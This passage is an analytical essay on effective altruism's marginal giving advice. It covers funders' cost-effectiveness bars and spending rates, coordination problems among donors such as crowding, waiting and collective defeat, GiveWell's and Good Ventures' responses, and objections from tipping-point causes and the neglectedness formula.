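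Defenders of the advice can recommend it without claiming that donors who ignore it do wrong. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, compares it to guidance about acts that are already beyond the call of duty. One option can be better than another without anyone deserving blame for choosing the worse one, and Chappell thinks it generally unreasonable to criticise people for supporting an excellent cause rather than the best one.

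### Fifty years of grants on one list

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, extends the rule to future grants. In a post about its 2022 funding for GiveWell, Open Philanthropy (2022) described what it would do if it could estimate the cost-effectiveness of every grant it might make that year and over the next 50 years. It would rank them all together and set money aside for each in turn, starting with the best, until the money ran out. The last grant it could afford would set the minimum cost-effectiveness for the others. It chose 50 years because its main donors want to give away their wealth within their lifetimes.

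Later grants need an adjustment, because money earns a return while it waits. At 7% a year, $1 million grows to about $2 million in ten years. A $2 million grant in 2032 therefore ranks level with a $1 million grant in 2022 if the two do the same total good. Here is a short imaginary list, using Coefficient Giving's units:

| Grant | Cost at the time | Good per dollar at the time | Money to set aside today | Good per dollar set aside |
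|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets where malaria is severe, now | $1 million | 2,000x | $1 million | 2,000x |
| A new vaccine, in ten years | $2 million | 900x | $1 million | 1,800x |
| Nets where malaria is milder, now | $1 million | 1,500x | $1 million | 1,500x |
| Nets where malaria is milder, in ten years | $2 million | 600x | $1 million | 1,200x |

A funder with $3 million can afford everything except the last row, so its bar is 1,500x. If the stock market falls and leaves it with $2 million, it should turn down the nets for the milder area and save $1 million for the vaccine, which raises its bar to 1,800x. The nets look much better per dollar when each option is judged on the day it is paid for, but the vaccine money has ten years to grow before then. The advice to give later is therefore the same as the advice to give elsewhere, except that the money goes to another year instead of another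 cause.

The ranking uses expected good, so risky grants can rank as high as safe ones. Coefficient Giving values a 10% chance of a 30,000x return about as highly as a near-certain 3,000x return.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that nobody can write the full list, so it used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with different random values for the uncertain quantities. The model includes reasons to spend early, since the best opportunities will shrink as poverty and child deaths decline, and new funders may take some of them. It also includes reasons to wait, because investments grow and research may find better programmes. The model's best estimate was that Open Philanthropy should spend 8–10% a year of the remaining assets it meant for programmes like GiveWell's. On $5 billion, that would be $400–500 million. The funder then sets its bar so that the coming year's grants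 above it add up to that amount.

A simpler model shows what such a figure depends on. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives a formula that goes back to work by Ramsey in 1928, which can be rearranged as:

share of assets to spend each year = r − (r − δ) ÷ η

Here r is the return on investments, δ is the rate at which spending loses value for each year of delay, and η is how steeply returns diminish. On the logarithmic assumption, η is 1 and the share to spend each year is δ, whatever the investments earn. Coefficient Giving's curve for GiveWell in 2021 was much flatter, with an η of 0.375. With that curve and a 7% return, the funder should spend 9% a year if δ is 7.75%, about 4% if δ is 6%, and about 12% if δ is 9%. When returns diminish slowly, a funder loses little by concentrating its spending in the best years, so small changes in the forecast greatly change how much it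 should spend now. Open Philanthropy's simulation was much more complex than this formula, but the formula is a reason to treat 8–10% as a product of that year's assumptions.

Small mistakes in dividing the money do little harm, so the case depends less on good estimates. Open Philanthropy calculated that giving GiveWell's charities $100 million more or less than the ideal amount would lose about as much impact as wasting $5 million. Near the best division, the last dollar does almost equal good everywhere, so moving money between causes changes the total little. The loss is roughly the amount misplaced times half the difference in marginal returns. In the example of causes A and B, putting $1 million too much into B leaves returns of 12 lives per million dollars in A and 8 in B, so the loss is 2 lives. Losses are only this small near the best division, though, and a funder has to rely on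 the same rough estimates to judge whether it is near.

The list also explains why a funder's support swings more for some work than for other work. In Open Philanthropy's illustration, the first $10 million for a bednet charity might achieve 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x, since the charity can move on to an area with slightly less malaria. For a charity researching malaria treatments, the figures might be 2,000x and 500x, because few specialists are left to hire. If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, the net charity, whose work economists would call elastic, loses half its money and the research charity loses none.

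The bar was about 1,100–1,200x in July 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations* reported raising it to slightly over 2,000x the next year. By July 2026 it was back to about 1,000x. Open Philanthropy had pointed out that if the bar differs between years, it could do more good by shifting money between them, so a perfectly planned bar would stay level after adjusting for investment returns. With hindsight, some of the money it spent at 1,100x in 2022 could have done more good when the bar was near 2,000x. Acting on new forecasts is coherent, but a funder that follows the rule faithfully can still spend in the wrong years.

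Forecasts about other donors matter as much as forecasts about assets. Coefficient Giving decided to spend sooner to smooth the total given by all funders over time. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) sets out the forecast behind that decision. The forecast multiplies three uncertain numbers: the value of very volatile assets, the share that will go to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which will reach global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving also expects that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world far richer and reduce the need for such giving, which is another reason to spend a fixed sum sooner.

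Trammell (2020) gives the opposite advice because it starts from different facts. When other funders are less patient, a patient philanthropist often does best to invest everything until rich enough to steer the whole schedule of spending, because the others are already funding present needs. In both cases, the funder spends in the years that others would leave underfunded.

### "What if everyone did that?"

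Effective altruists advise people to give where the next dollar will do the most good, taking into account what others are giving. A common objection is that if everyone followed this advice, bednet charities would have more money than they could use while every other good cause closed. But the advice is not to fund bednets regardless of what others do, and the best place to give changes as other people donate. Similarly, "join the shortest queue" is sound advice for shoppers, even though it would go badly if they all chose a queue at the same moment and refused to look again.

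In the earlier example, cause A has $9 million and cause B has $1 million. Suppose 1,000 new donors arrive one at a time with $10,000 each. For the first donor, money does six times as much good in B as in A. After 250 donors have given to B, it has $3.5 million, and money there does about 1.7 times as much good. After 500, B has $6 million, and an extra dollar does the same good in either cause. The other 500 donors should then split their money, with $3 million going to A and $2 million to B. If everyone follows the advice as it changes, they divide the money as a single wise funder would have.

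The donors might instead all act on the first day's advice. The table compares the results.

| How donors give the new $10 million | Money in A | Money in B | Lives the new money saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the old proportions | $18 million | $2 million | 69 |
| All to B, on the first day's advice | $9 million | $11 million | 96 |
| Following the advice as it changes | $12 million | $8 million | 100 |

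Even when all the new money goes to B, it does 96% of the good it could have done, and far more than if donors had kept to the existing proportions. So overshooting is not necessarily worse than ignoring the advice. The critics do have a point about larger crowds, because on these curves, giving everything to B does less good than keeping the old proportions once the new money passes about $29 million, nearly three times the causes' combined starting funding.

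A rush on that scale is very unlikely across philanthropy as a whole. Oehlsen cites a count of foundations in 23 countries that together gave over $150 billion a year, and Coefficient Giving's entire $1 billion for GiveWell is less than 1% of that. Donors could much more easily overfund a single charity or a small cause.

The reply depends on diminishing returns. If returns rise with funding, moving money to the better cause widens the gap, and the division that equalises returns can be the worst one instead of the best. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticises the assumption of diminishing returns, which he treats as part of effective altruist research methods and not as a core principle of the movement. Chappell sees this as an ordinary disagreement about particular cases. Chappell expects that if there were compelling evidence that a large grant for systemic change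 would do disproportionate good, big funders would pay for it and people on the EA Forum would try to organise smaller donors to join in. This is a good defence of the principle of doing the most good, which doesn't assume that returns follow a particular curve. But it is a prediction about what funders would do, and a donor who only compares the effects of the next dollar may never come across the evidence that would prompt such a grant.

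Donors also need to know what others have given, and soon enough to act on it. Even people who follow the subject closely can get this wrong. In the discussion under *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, the GiveWell employee who warned donors about guessing its capacity said that many people had assumed earlier in 2026 that GiveWell could grant at most $500–600 million that year. Its expected grantmaking then roughly doubled when it expected to raise more. Anyone who had given elsewhere because they thought GiveWell had reached its limit had relied on a limit that didn't exist. Another participant replied that GiveWell must have some limit, and that donors could reasonably wait to see whether it spent the money. Both positions are consistent with the rule, since they differ only about the facts.

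Finally, the reply assumes that donors want the same thing, or can at least predict each other. The 1,000 donors in the example above all wanted to save lives and could see the current totals. Real donors often have different beliefs and goals, and the Global Priorities Institute's open research questions include the coordination failures this can cause. Announcing plans in advance partly solves the problem. Open Philanthropy (2021) published the amounts it expected to give GiveWell over the next two years, partly so that other donors would know their gifts wouldn't simply reduce its own. It tentatively planned $500 million for 2022, but its assets fell and it gave $350 million.

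## The objection from donors who react to one another

In the reply to "what if everyone did that?", donors give one at a time, see what earlier donors gave and want the same thing. Real donors often give in the same few weeks of December, guess at one another's plans, and disagree about which charity is second best. Advice that is right for each donor can then lead to a bad result for the group. Donors may give too much to one cause, hold back in the hope that somebody else will pay, or stay with a mediocre plan because nobody wants to be the first to leave it.

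### Crowding into one cause

In the earlier example of causes A and B, 1,000 new donors with $10 million between them all follow the first day's advice. Their gifts bring B to $11 million and leave A at $9 million, when the best split would be $8 million for B and $12 million for A. The extra $3 million saves about 13 lives in B but would have saved about 17 in A.

That is a small loss for a single round of giving, but many charities need their money again every year. Suppose the regular supporters of A and B give $9 million and $1 million annually, while the 1,000 newer donors all choose whichever cause received less money according to last year's accounts. In the first year they choose B, which leaves A with $9 million and B with $11 million. The next year they choose A, which leaves A with $19 million and B with $1 million. Their money saves about 45 lives that year, compared with 96 the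 year before. If they keep switching, they save about 70 lives a year on average, almost exactly what they would have saved by ignoring the advice and giving in the old proportions.

An adviser can prevent most of this by recommending shares instead of a single winner. Here, 70% of the new money should go to B and 30% to A. The donors don't need to split their gifts. If each of them drew lots with a 70% chance of B, the total for B would usually come within $300,000 of the ideal $7 million. The adviser has to guess how much money is coming, but a bad guess would do little harm. If $20 million arrived instead of $10 million, B's ideal share would fall to 55%, and keeping to 70% would save about 139 lives instead of 141.

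Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* reports a related proposal from Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that people should give to any charity they think is among the best for the community as a whole to fund. This stops donors from all rushing to fill the latest funding gap. Somebody still has to track how much those charities have received, because the rule doesn't identify which ones already have enough.

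### Waiting for someone else to pay

Up-to-date funding totals help donors avoid crowding, but they can also encourage donors to wait. Suppose Ines and Ruth each have $1 million. A charity they both admire has a $1 million gap, and filling it is worth 10 units to each of them. Each also has a charity that only she values, where $1 million is worth 6 units to her. If both try to fill the shared charity's gap, the second million adds nothing.

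| | Ruth fills the gap | Ruth gives to her favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Ines fills the gap | 10 each | Ines 10, Ruth 16 |
| Ines gives to her favourite | Ines 16, Ruth 10 | 6 each |

Ines and Ruth would each like the other to pay to fill the gap. Ines does better by funding her own favourite whenever she thinks Ruth is more than 40% likely to fill the gap, and the same goes for Ruth. If they can only guess what the other will do, and neither is more stubborn, each ends up with a 40% chance of filling it. The gap then stays open 36% of the time, although both women think filling it is the best use of the first million.

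The two donors could do better by splitting the gap. If each puts in $500,000 and gives the rest to her favourite, and half the money does half the good there, each gets 13. But each gains by convincing the other that she won't pay, so neither has much reason to be honest about her plans.

The conflict disappears if Ines and Ruth both care about both favourites. Each then scores 16 when exactly one of them fills the gap, 12 when neither does and 10 when both do. Neither minds who pays, so they only need to find out which of them will fill the gap, and neither gains by hiding anything.

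Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, prove a general version of this for people who share the same values and beliefs. If everyone else follows the plan with the highest expected value for the whole group, no member can do better by departing from it, because any improvement would produce a plan better than the best one. The group may still fail to find that plan.

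Donors are less likely to share beliefs than values. Ines and Ruth might both want only to help poor children, but Ines trusts the evidence for deworming and Ruth doesn't. Deworming is then worth 6 to Ines and very little to Ruth, and the waiting game returns. Effective altruists agree about more than most groups of donors do, but they still disagree about many questions like this one.

### Settling for the worse plan

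Donors who agree about everything can also get stuck. Suppose two people each choose between options X and Y, and the numbers show how much good they do together:

| | Second person chooses X | Second person chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| First person chooses X | 2 | 0 |
| First person chooses Y | 0 | 1 |

If both choose Y, each does the most good she can given the other's choice, but together they could do twice as much by both choosing X. The philosopher Donald Regan used games like this in 1980 to criticise act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences among those available to the person.

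Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, uses the argument against effective altruism. Dietz imagines two donors choosing between GiveDirectly and a group that lobbies to remove restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. Two gifts to the lobbyists would remove the restrictions and lift millions out of poverty, but one gift would achieve nothing. If both donors give to GiveDirectly, each has followed effective altruism's advice, but together they have missed the chance to help millions.

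Dietz argues that effective altruism is incomplete, because it tells each person to do the most good but doesn't recognise an obligation on the group to do the most good together. The proposed remedy is "team reasoning", in which a person asks what the group should do and then does her part, provided she expects others to do theirs. Dietz doesn't conclude that a donor should support a campaign that is bound to fail. As Regan showed, whenever a group achieves the best outcome open to it, each member is also doing the best she can given what the others do. Dietz also worries that the preference for neglected causes will keep effective altruists away from politics, because political campaigns attract so much attention.

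Broi replies that a collective duty won't lead a donor to the right choice if she misunderstands the situation or thinks the other donor does. If both understand it, and each knows that the other does, they will probably both choose X anyway. Broi cites Browne's argument that team reasoning only makes sense for someone who expects others to use it, and anyone with that expectation already has an ordinary reason to choose X.

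Broi also gives the more practical answer that real donors can write to each other before choosing, whereas Regan's players can only pick X or Y. A person who wants to do the most good will write if it is likely enough to help. If both donors would otherwise choose Y, and writing reduces the total good by 0.1 units, it is worth trying whenever it has more than a 10% chance of getting both to switch to X.

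Broi also doesn't think that political giving usually looks like Dietz's example. Dietz had suggested that the $25 million Giving What We Can's members had donated by then might have done more good in the 2016 Brexit and US presidential votes, while admitting this was hard to know. Hillary Clinton outspent Donald Trump by about $370 million and still lost. Broi argues that one more donor to such a campaign would expect to raise its chance of winning slightly, and ten donors would expect to raise it roughly ten times as much, or somewhat less. If so, no donor has to wait for the others.

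Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* makes the objection harder to answer by adding an adviser. Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as he can, consults an organisation similar to the effective altruist ones. It tells him that political reform would be very valuable but needs many people, who are unlikely to join in, so he should earn money and donate it. Henry then realises that many of his ablest peers have received the same advice. These peers might have joined him in working for reform, so the organisation has helped to make its own prediction true.

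Hayward also shows why a sensible way of guessing what others will do can fail in a large group. In the two-person game above, someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to choose X or Y should choose X, because its expected value is 1, compared with 0.5 for Y. But suppose a campaign needs at least eight of ten donors. If a donor thinks each of the other nine is equally likely to join or stay out, there is only about a 7% chance that exactly seven of them will join and her gift will decide the result. She should then stay out unless the campaign would do more than about 14 times as much good as her gift would elsewhere, and the other nine can reason the same way.

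Broi's answer works well for a few large funders who know one another, because they can meet and agree on a plan. It works less well for thousands of readers of the same website, who can't all meet. Only their adviser can count them, and it makes a mistake if it advises each reader as if no one else were listening. Hayward doubts that advice alone can fix this, because each reader would still need to expect the others to take part. An adviser could provide that assurance through conditional pledges, in which readers promise money to a campaign but pay only if enough others promise too.

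### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Talking doesn't help when the problem is what the donors want. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project certainly saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. Each risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will work.

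If both donors choose the risky projects, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both choose the safe ones, they save four lives but also do some harm. Yet if each dislikes the risk of personally achieving nothing, each will choose the safe project when its harm is small enough, whatever the other does. They can end up with this worse result even if they discuss the choice first. The paper calls this collective defeat. It doesn't happen if they care about the risk to the total number of lives saved, because choosing both risky projects carries no risk to the total.

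The paper also gives an example closer to ordinary giving. Mustafa, a donor with $1,000, thinks that nets are slightly better than deworming, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money might reduce the chance that he achieves nothing to 25%, but it also slightly lowers the good he can expect to do. Thousands of other donors already support both programmes, so splitting mostly protects him from having personally achieved nothing.

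The problem doesn't lie in marginal advice itself, because people who maximise the expected value of the difference they make avoid collective defeat. But effective altruists often talk about "making a difference", which a donor can easily take to mean that her own gift must visibly have helped. Funders have to deal with a similar wish among small donors, who want their dollar to add a dollar to the charity they chose.

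### GiveWell's attempts to be fair

GiveWell ran into the waiting problem in December 2014 and explained how it was handling it in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. In its example, two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. GiveWell thought they should be honest with each other and each pay half.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was the largest donor following GiveWell's recommendations, and was giving slightly more than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. It could have waited until the end of the giving season and then topped up each charity to its exact target. That would have prevented crowding, but it would have made other donors' choices almost meaningless. If someone gave one charity an extra $1,000, Good Ventures would have given that charity $1,000 less and another $1,000 more.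 Individuals would also have had a reason to wait until Good Ventures had committed. So Good Ventures fixed and announced its grants before the season began.

For the same reason, GiveWell decided not to publish frequent updates on how much each charity had received. It would post a notice only when a charity seemed sure to receive as much money as it could use well. GiveWell accepted some risk of overfunding to discourage donors from waiting, which seems right if its estimates of each charity's limit were rough anyway.

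A harder case involved a donor who had privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted the charity to receive no more than $6.3 million, and the donor preferred a limit of $8.3 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would steer other money away, and the charity would end up with about $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, the charity would have ended up with about $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target of $6.8 million, halfway between those two outcomes.

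This only halves the reward for secrecy. An open donor adds $500,000 to the charity's income, while a secretive one could add the full $1 million. David Barry, a commenter on the post, suggested weighting the two totals by the money behind them, $3.3 million on GiveWell's side and $1 million on the donor's, which would make the target $6.53 million. That gives less power to one person with an unusual view, but the open donor would add only about $230,000, so secrecy would be even more tempting.

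Later that month, in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II*, GiveWell discussed the money that donors had given it to pass on to charities at its discretion. A pool like this works well against crowding because its managers can act last. In the example of causes A and B, a pool with $3 million of the new $10 million could wait until the other donors had put $7 million into B, then give everything to A. This would produce the ideal division without any coordination among the other donors.

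Donors outside the pool who care about one particular charity lose out. In GiveWell's example, Barbara gives $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which later reaches its funding limit. GiveWell then sends its pooled money elsewhere, so Barbara's gift has in effect gone to other charities. GiveWell asked five long-standing donors about this, and they weren't especially worried. One pointed out that a charity with too much money this year will probably get less next year anyway. GiveWell tentatively decided to send pooled money elsewhere once a charity reached its limit, but to raise that limit by half the gift of anyone who wrote in to disagree.

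### Paying for half the gap

A large funder can also deal with waiting by paying for a fixed part of a gap and leaving the rest to others. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) discusses this practice, which the Open Philanthropy Project had described in 2015 as a possible strategy for Good Ventures. The hope was that each extra dollar from a small donor would give the charity an extra dollar, because Good Ventures wouldn't reduce its share.

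In the game above, splitting the cost works if Ruth believes that Ines will pay exactly half. Ruth then gets 13 by paying the other half and at most 11 by giving everything to her favourite, even if half-filling the gap does half the good. But Ines could do better by announcing that she will pay nothing. If Ruth believes her, Ruth fills the gap alone and Ines gets 16. A promise can stop donors from waiting for each other, but it also lets whoever promises first decide how to split the cost.

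GiveWell suggested that 50% was a fair share for Good Ventures. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors that a share above 80% seemed fairer. Hoffman also saw no reason to treat small donors as opponents when they hadn't tried to exploit Good Ventures. In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, Hoffman added that splitting the funding makes sense only on very pessimistic assumptions about effective altruists' ability to cooperate, and that nobody seemed to have tested those assumptions seriously.

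Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, explains how Open Philanthropy was deciding which grants to recommend to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy didn't want a reputation for filling every good funding gap it found, because future donors would then learn to avoid the causes it liked, and those causes might end up with much less money overall. This worry is reasonable, but it supports leaving some room for other donors, not any particular percentage. Leaving that room also means some good work may go unfunded while the foundation waits for donors who never come.

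Splitting also has a weakness, because an unfilled gap may carry over to the next year. Suppose it carries over in full, and a foundation pays half of whatever gap it finds each year. If a small donor gives an extra $1 million now, next year's gap is $1 million smaller and the foundation gives $500,000 less. It gives $250,000 less the year after, and $125,000 less the year after that. Its giving has then fallen by $875,000 in total, and the reduction eventually approaches the full $1 million. The small donor's gift still frees the foundation's money for other uses, but more slowly.

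*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* suggests paying half of each year's new gap and ignoring what is left over from earlier years, which gives the foundation less control over how much the charity receives. The post adds that many charities don't have this problem, because most of their donors give small amounts in response to letters or at social events and don't adjust to the charity's needs. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), notes from a discussion with an economist about donor coordination, points out that any model of giving depends on why people give. Someone who gives for the "warm glow", the pleasure of giving itself, has less reason to stop when another donor steps in. The objection therefore matters most for charities whose supporters closely follow evaluators like GiveWell.

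Good Ventures soon changed its approach. According to a note later added to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), from 2016 it based its grants to GiveWell's top charities on a budget that reflected its total giving and priorities, not on the size of the charities' funding gaps.

### Promising an amount in advance

If a large funder fixes its budget in advance, small donors' gifts don't change how much it gives, at least for that year. In 2022, Open Philanthropy used a model to estimate that it should give GiveWell's charities roughly $250–450 million, depending partly on how much GiveWell raised from others. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain that it committed to $350 million, in the middle of that range, rather than waiting to see how much others gave, because it didn't want their gifts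 to reduce its own.

This was a cheap way to reassure them, because Open Philanthropy thought that a fairly wide range of amounts would be roughly optimal.

However, other donors also react to announcements. Berger felt partly responsible for GiveWell's funding gap that year because he thought some donors had held off after hearing about the tentative $500 million plan and GiveWell's expectation that it would save some money for later. Then the larger grant didn't come. A commitment protects other donors from the funder's reactions to them, but the funder can still badly mislead them by publishing a figure before it is ready to keep to it.

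### Schemes with formal rules

Economists and computer scientists have designed rules for dividing donors' money according to their preferences. In an example from *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023), one donor has $900 and supports three charities. Another has $100 and supports one of those three plus a fourth.

| How they divide the money | Each of the two charities only the $900 donor supports | Charity both support | Charity only the $100 donor supports |
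|---|---|---|---|
| A central body gives equal amounts | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Each donor splits her own money equally | $300 | $350 | $50 |
| The proposed rule | $300 | $300 | $100 |

Giving the charities equal amounts would send $150 of the first donor's money to a charity she doesn't support. If the donors act separately, the second gives $50 to a charity that already has $300 from the first. Under the proposed rule, the second donor gives everything to the charity that nobody else supports, and all the money still goes to charities its owner supports.

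The rule assumes that donors have Leontief preferences. In the simplest version, each donor wants the worst-funded of her chosen charities to get as much as possible. Brandt and colleagues prove that there is then exactly one division of the donations that gives no donor a reason to move her money, and that nobody gains by lying about her preferences. Donors can reach this division without a central body, as long as the charities disclose what they receive. If donors give repeatedly, each time doing what looks best after seeing the earlier gifts, the overall proportions approach the same division.

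These are strong results, but effective altruists don't usually have such preferences. A donor who cares about the good done per dollar has no reason to give each charity a similar amount. If she sees her chosen charities as perfect substitutes, so that a dollar does equal good in any of them, the only efficient division in the example gives all $1,000 to the charity both donors support. Brandt and colleagues also describe earlier work on donors like this, which found that no rule can at once be efficient, discourage lying and guarantee that some money goes to a charity each donor approves of. Effective altruists who believe in diminishing returns fall between the two models, so neither set of results is conclusive for them.

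The proposed rule also covers only money that donors have already set aside for the scheme, so it doesn't deal with someone like Ruth, who could keep her $1 million out and spend it on her own favourite. Conitzer and Sandholm, whose work Brandt and colleagues summarise, designed a system that might help, in which donors make gifts conditional on what others give. In Dietz's immigration example, neither donor's money would go to the lobbyists unless the other's did, so neither would risk wasting it. Ines could offer $500,000 for the gap if Ruth gives the same. Ruth gets 13 if she accepts, 10 if she refuses and fills the gap alone, and 6 if she leaves it open, so she has no reason to wait.

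## The objection from causes that pay off in large steps

Conditional gifts can bring enough donors together only if somebody knows how much money the cause needs. This hardly matters for bed nets, because half the money buys about half the nets. But a campaign to change a law may produce no benefit until the law passes. Anyone who judges the next dollar by what earlier dollars achieved will then advise donors to give elsewhere, perhaps just before the campaign would have won.

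### Two farmers and a rock

Côté and Steuwer (2022) develop this objection at length in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They agree that donors should care about cost-effectiveness but object to how charity evaluators estimate it. By their account, evaluators divide the good a charity has done by the money it has spent or, when they have better data, compare the latest change in results with the latest change in costs. Evaluators then predict that the next dollar will do about as much good, as long as the charity has room for more funding. Côté and Steuwer call this method "myopic marginalism". It works only if benefits vary smoothly with the size of a programme.

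Their simplest example is a farmer, Mnemosyne, who needs to move a lump of hardened magma from her field. It is too heavy for one person, so she calls her wife, Scathach, and they move it together. Mnemosyne achieved nothing alone, and the lump moved only once Scathach joined her, though neither is the better worker. If Mnemosyne has many more lumps to move and judges future workers by what the first worker achieved, she will never hire anybody.

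She should think about pairs. If a worker costs $50 and a cleared lump is worth $150, hiring one worker loses $50 and hiring two gains $50. Côté and Steuwer make the point with the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. It gives each person her average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. Mnemosyne adds nothing if she arrives first and one lump if she arrives second, so her Shapley value is half a lump, and so is Scathach's.

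That is a fair way to share the credit, but it doesn't tell either woman whether to turn up. Mnemosyne's help is worth a whole lump if Scathach is already there, and nothing if nobody else is coming. An employer who can hire both only needs to know what the pair costs and what they can do together.

### Customs that collapse

Among real cases, Côté and Steuwer are most concerned with oppressive customs, such as female genital mutilation and footbinding. A family may follow such a custom only because a daughter who escapes it will struggle to marry while other families keep to it. As more families stop, these daughters have less trouble marrying, until the remaining families are better off stopping too. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China and then ended within a generation.

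In a hypothetical village, 100 families have one daughter each. The custom does each girl 6 units of harm. A girl who escapes it loses 0.1 units for every family that still follows it, because those families won't let their sons marry her. A charity persuades the families one at a time.

| Families persuaded | Total effect on the village |
|---|---|
| 10 | −30 |
| 20 | −40 |
| 30 | −30 |
| 39 | −4 |
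| 40 | +600, once the others follow |

Once 40 families have stopped, the next one would lose 5.9 units by stopping but avoid 6 units of harm, so it and the remaining families will stop without being persuaded. An evaluator who visited when only 20 or 30 families had stopped would have concluded that the charity was doing harm.

Côté and Steuwer say that everyone persuaded before the tipping point makes things worse on balance. In this village that is true only of the first 20 families. After that, each new family eases the penalty on those that have already stopped, so a careful observer could see things improving before the custom collapsed, but still wouldn't know that the fortieth family was worth about 600 units.

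The charity needs to know how many families it must persuade. According to Côté and Steuwer, the Shapley value could in principle give an accurate estimate of what such work is worth, but computing it requires knowing what many hypothetical groups would achieve, which nobody knows. In a village of identical families, however, the Shapley value is easy to work out. It is 6 units per family wherever the tipping point lies, so the charity couldn't use it to decide whether to budget for 40 families or 80.

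The shortage of information is still a serious problem. Tipping points may vary with local conditions, such as how religious people are, and there are few past cases to learn from. Only China practised footbinding, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the end of footbinding there is any guide to ending genital mutilation in Eritrea.

Evaluators may not be this short-sighted. Coefficient Giving's estimate for the lead-paint scanner, for instance, rested on the chances of future steps, not on past results. A commenter on the forum post *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong* similarly argued that most effective altruists would endorse plenty of work whose benefits are lumpy. Côté and Steuwer mainly criticize the methods used to choose short lists of global poverty charities, and their description fits those methods better. Even there, GiveWell doesn't simply assume that a charity's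 overall record will continue, since it compares particular places.

### Low-hanging fruit

Broi's main reply to Dietz was that real donors can talk to each other, but Broi thinks there is a better objection to the working assumptions of effective altruists. Effective altruists commonly assume that returns diminish and that donors should start with the "low-hanging fruit", opportunities that do a lot of good at first and then run out. In a popular talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt compared these to gold nuggets lying on the ground. Broi points out that there might also be a large seam deep underground, which a big enough group should dig for without stopping to collect the nuggets.

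Broi's numbers can be adapted to a single funder with two equal grants to make. The first grant to a quick fix does 0.6 units of good, and a second adds 0.4. A political reform achieves nothing with one grant and 2 units with both. A funder that always picks the best use for the next grant will choose the quick fix twice and do half as much good as it could have. It makes this mistake even with no other funders to coordinate with, because it looks only one grant ahead.

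If reforms like this exist, a funder may do better to save until it can afford one, and small donors may need to pool their money. Broi (2019), in *Summary of my academic paper “Effective Altruism and Systemic Change”*, suggests comparing causes by how much good some larger sum would do, instead of the next dollar. In the example, the reform ranks first when the options are compared by what two grants would do.

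Broi also raises the possibility that the quick fix could make the reform harder, but doesn't try to measure this effect. When a charity provides a service that the government should provide, the people best able to put pressure on the government may start using the charity instead. The quick fix would then do harm that isn't counted in its results.

Broi doesn't find the objection convincing as it stands. It shows that effective altruists might miss a reform with increasing returns, but it doesn't show that such a reform is available. Uncontroversial examples are hard to find, and if such reforms are rare, the objection probably fails.

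### The trouble with neglectedness

A related argument on the EA Forum concerns the formula 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes by scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness here means the percentage increase in resources from an extra dollar.

*Against neglectedness* raises several problems with the formula. If nobody has worked on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, so the formula breaks down. Its middle terms also cancel, so they can't affect the answer. And the percentage increase depends on what other people have given. A gift of $100 adds 0.1% to $100,000, while a gift of $200 adds only 0.02% to $1 million.

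When 80,000 Hours scores causes, it avoids dividing by zero by assuming that at least $1 million a year is already spent on every problem. Splitting a hard estimate into easier ones can also be useful even if the terms cancel. But because they cancel, the formula is true however returns behave, so it gives no reason to expect diminishing returns. Solvability is the term that has to reflect how returns change as spending grows. 80,000 Hours said something similar about a draft of the critique, explaining that solvability measures how progress on a problem responds to a percentage increase in resources.

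The formula can mislead people who treat solvability as a fixed property of a problem. Suppose a project costs exactly $10 million and does no good until it is finished. When it has $1 million, another million doubles its resources but solves none of the problem. When it has $9 million, another million adds only 11% to its resources but solves the whole problem. Neglectedness is nine times as high in the first case, so the formula gives the right answer in both cases only if someone estimates solvability again at each level of funding.

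*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* proposes a sensible fix, which is to measure tractability as the share of a problem solved per dollar and use the money already spent only to find the problem's place on its returns curve. Past spending then counts against a cause if returns diminish steadily, but may count in its favour if a large jump in returns lies ahead.

*Against neglectedness* calls problems where most of the value comes at the end, such as wiping out a disease or developing a new vaccine, "clustered value problems". If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, each hour contributes equally, whether early or late. That is a reasonable way to share the credit for a finished project, but a donor choosing where to give also has to consider that the project may stall.

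Very neglected causes can have a different problem. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes looking into the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first counting it as an advantage that almost nobody was working on them. But starting work on a new cause has set-up costs, including learning about a subject nobody else has studied, so the first dollars may achieve less than later ones, even if returns diminish after that.

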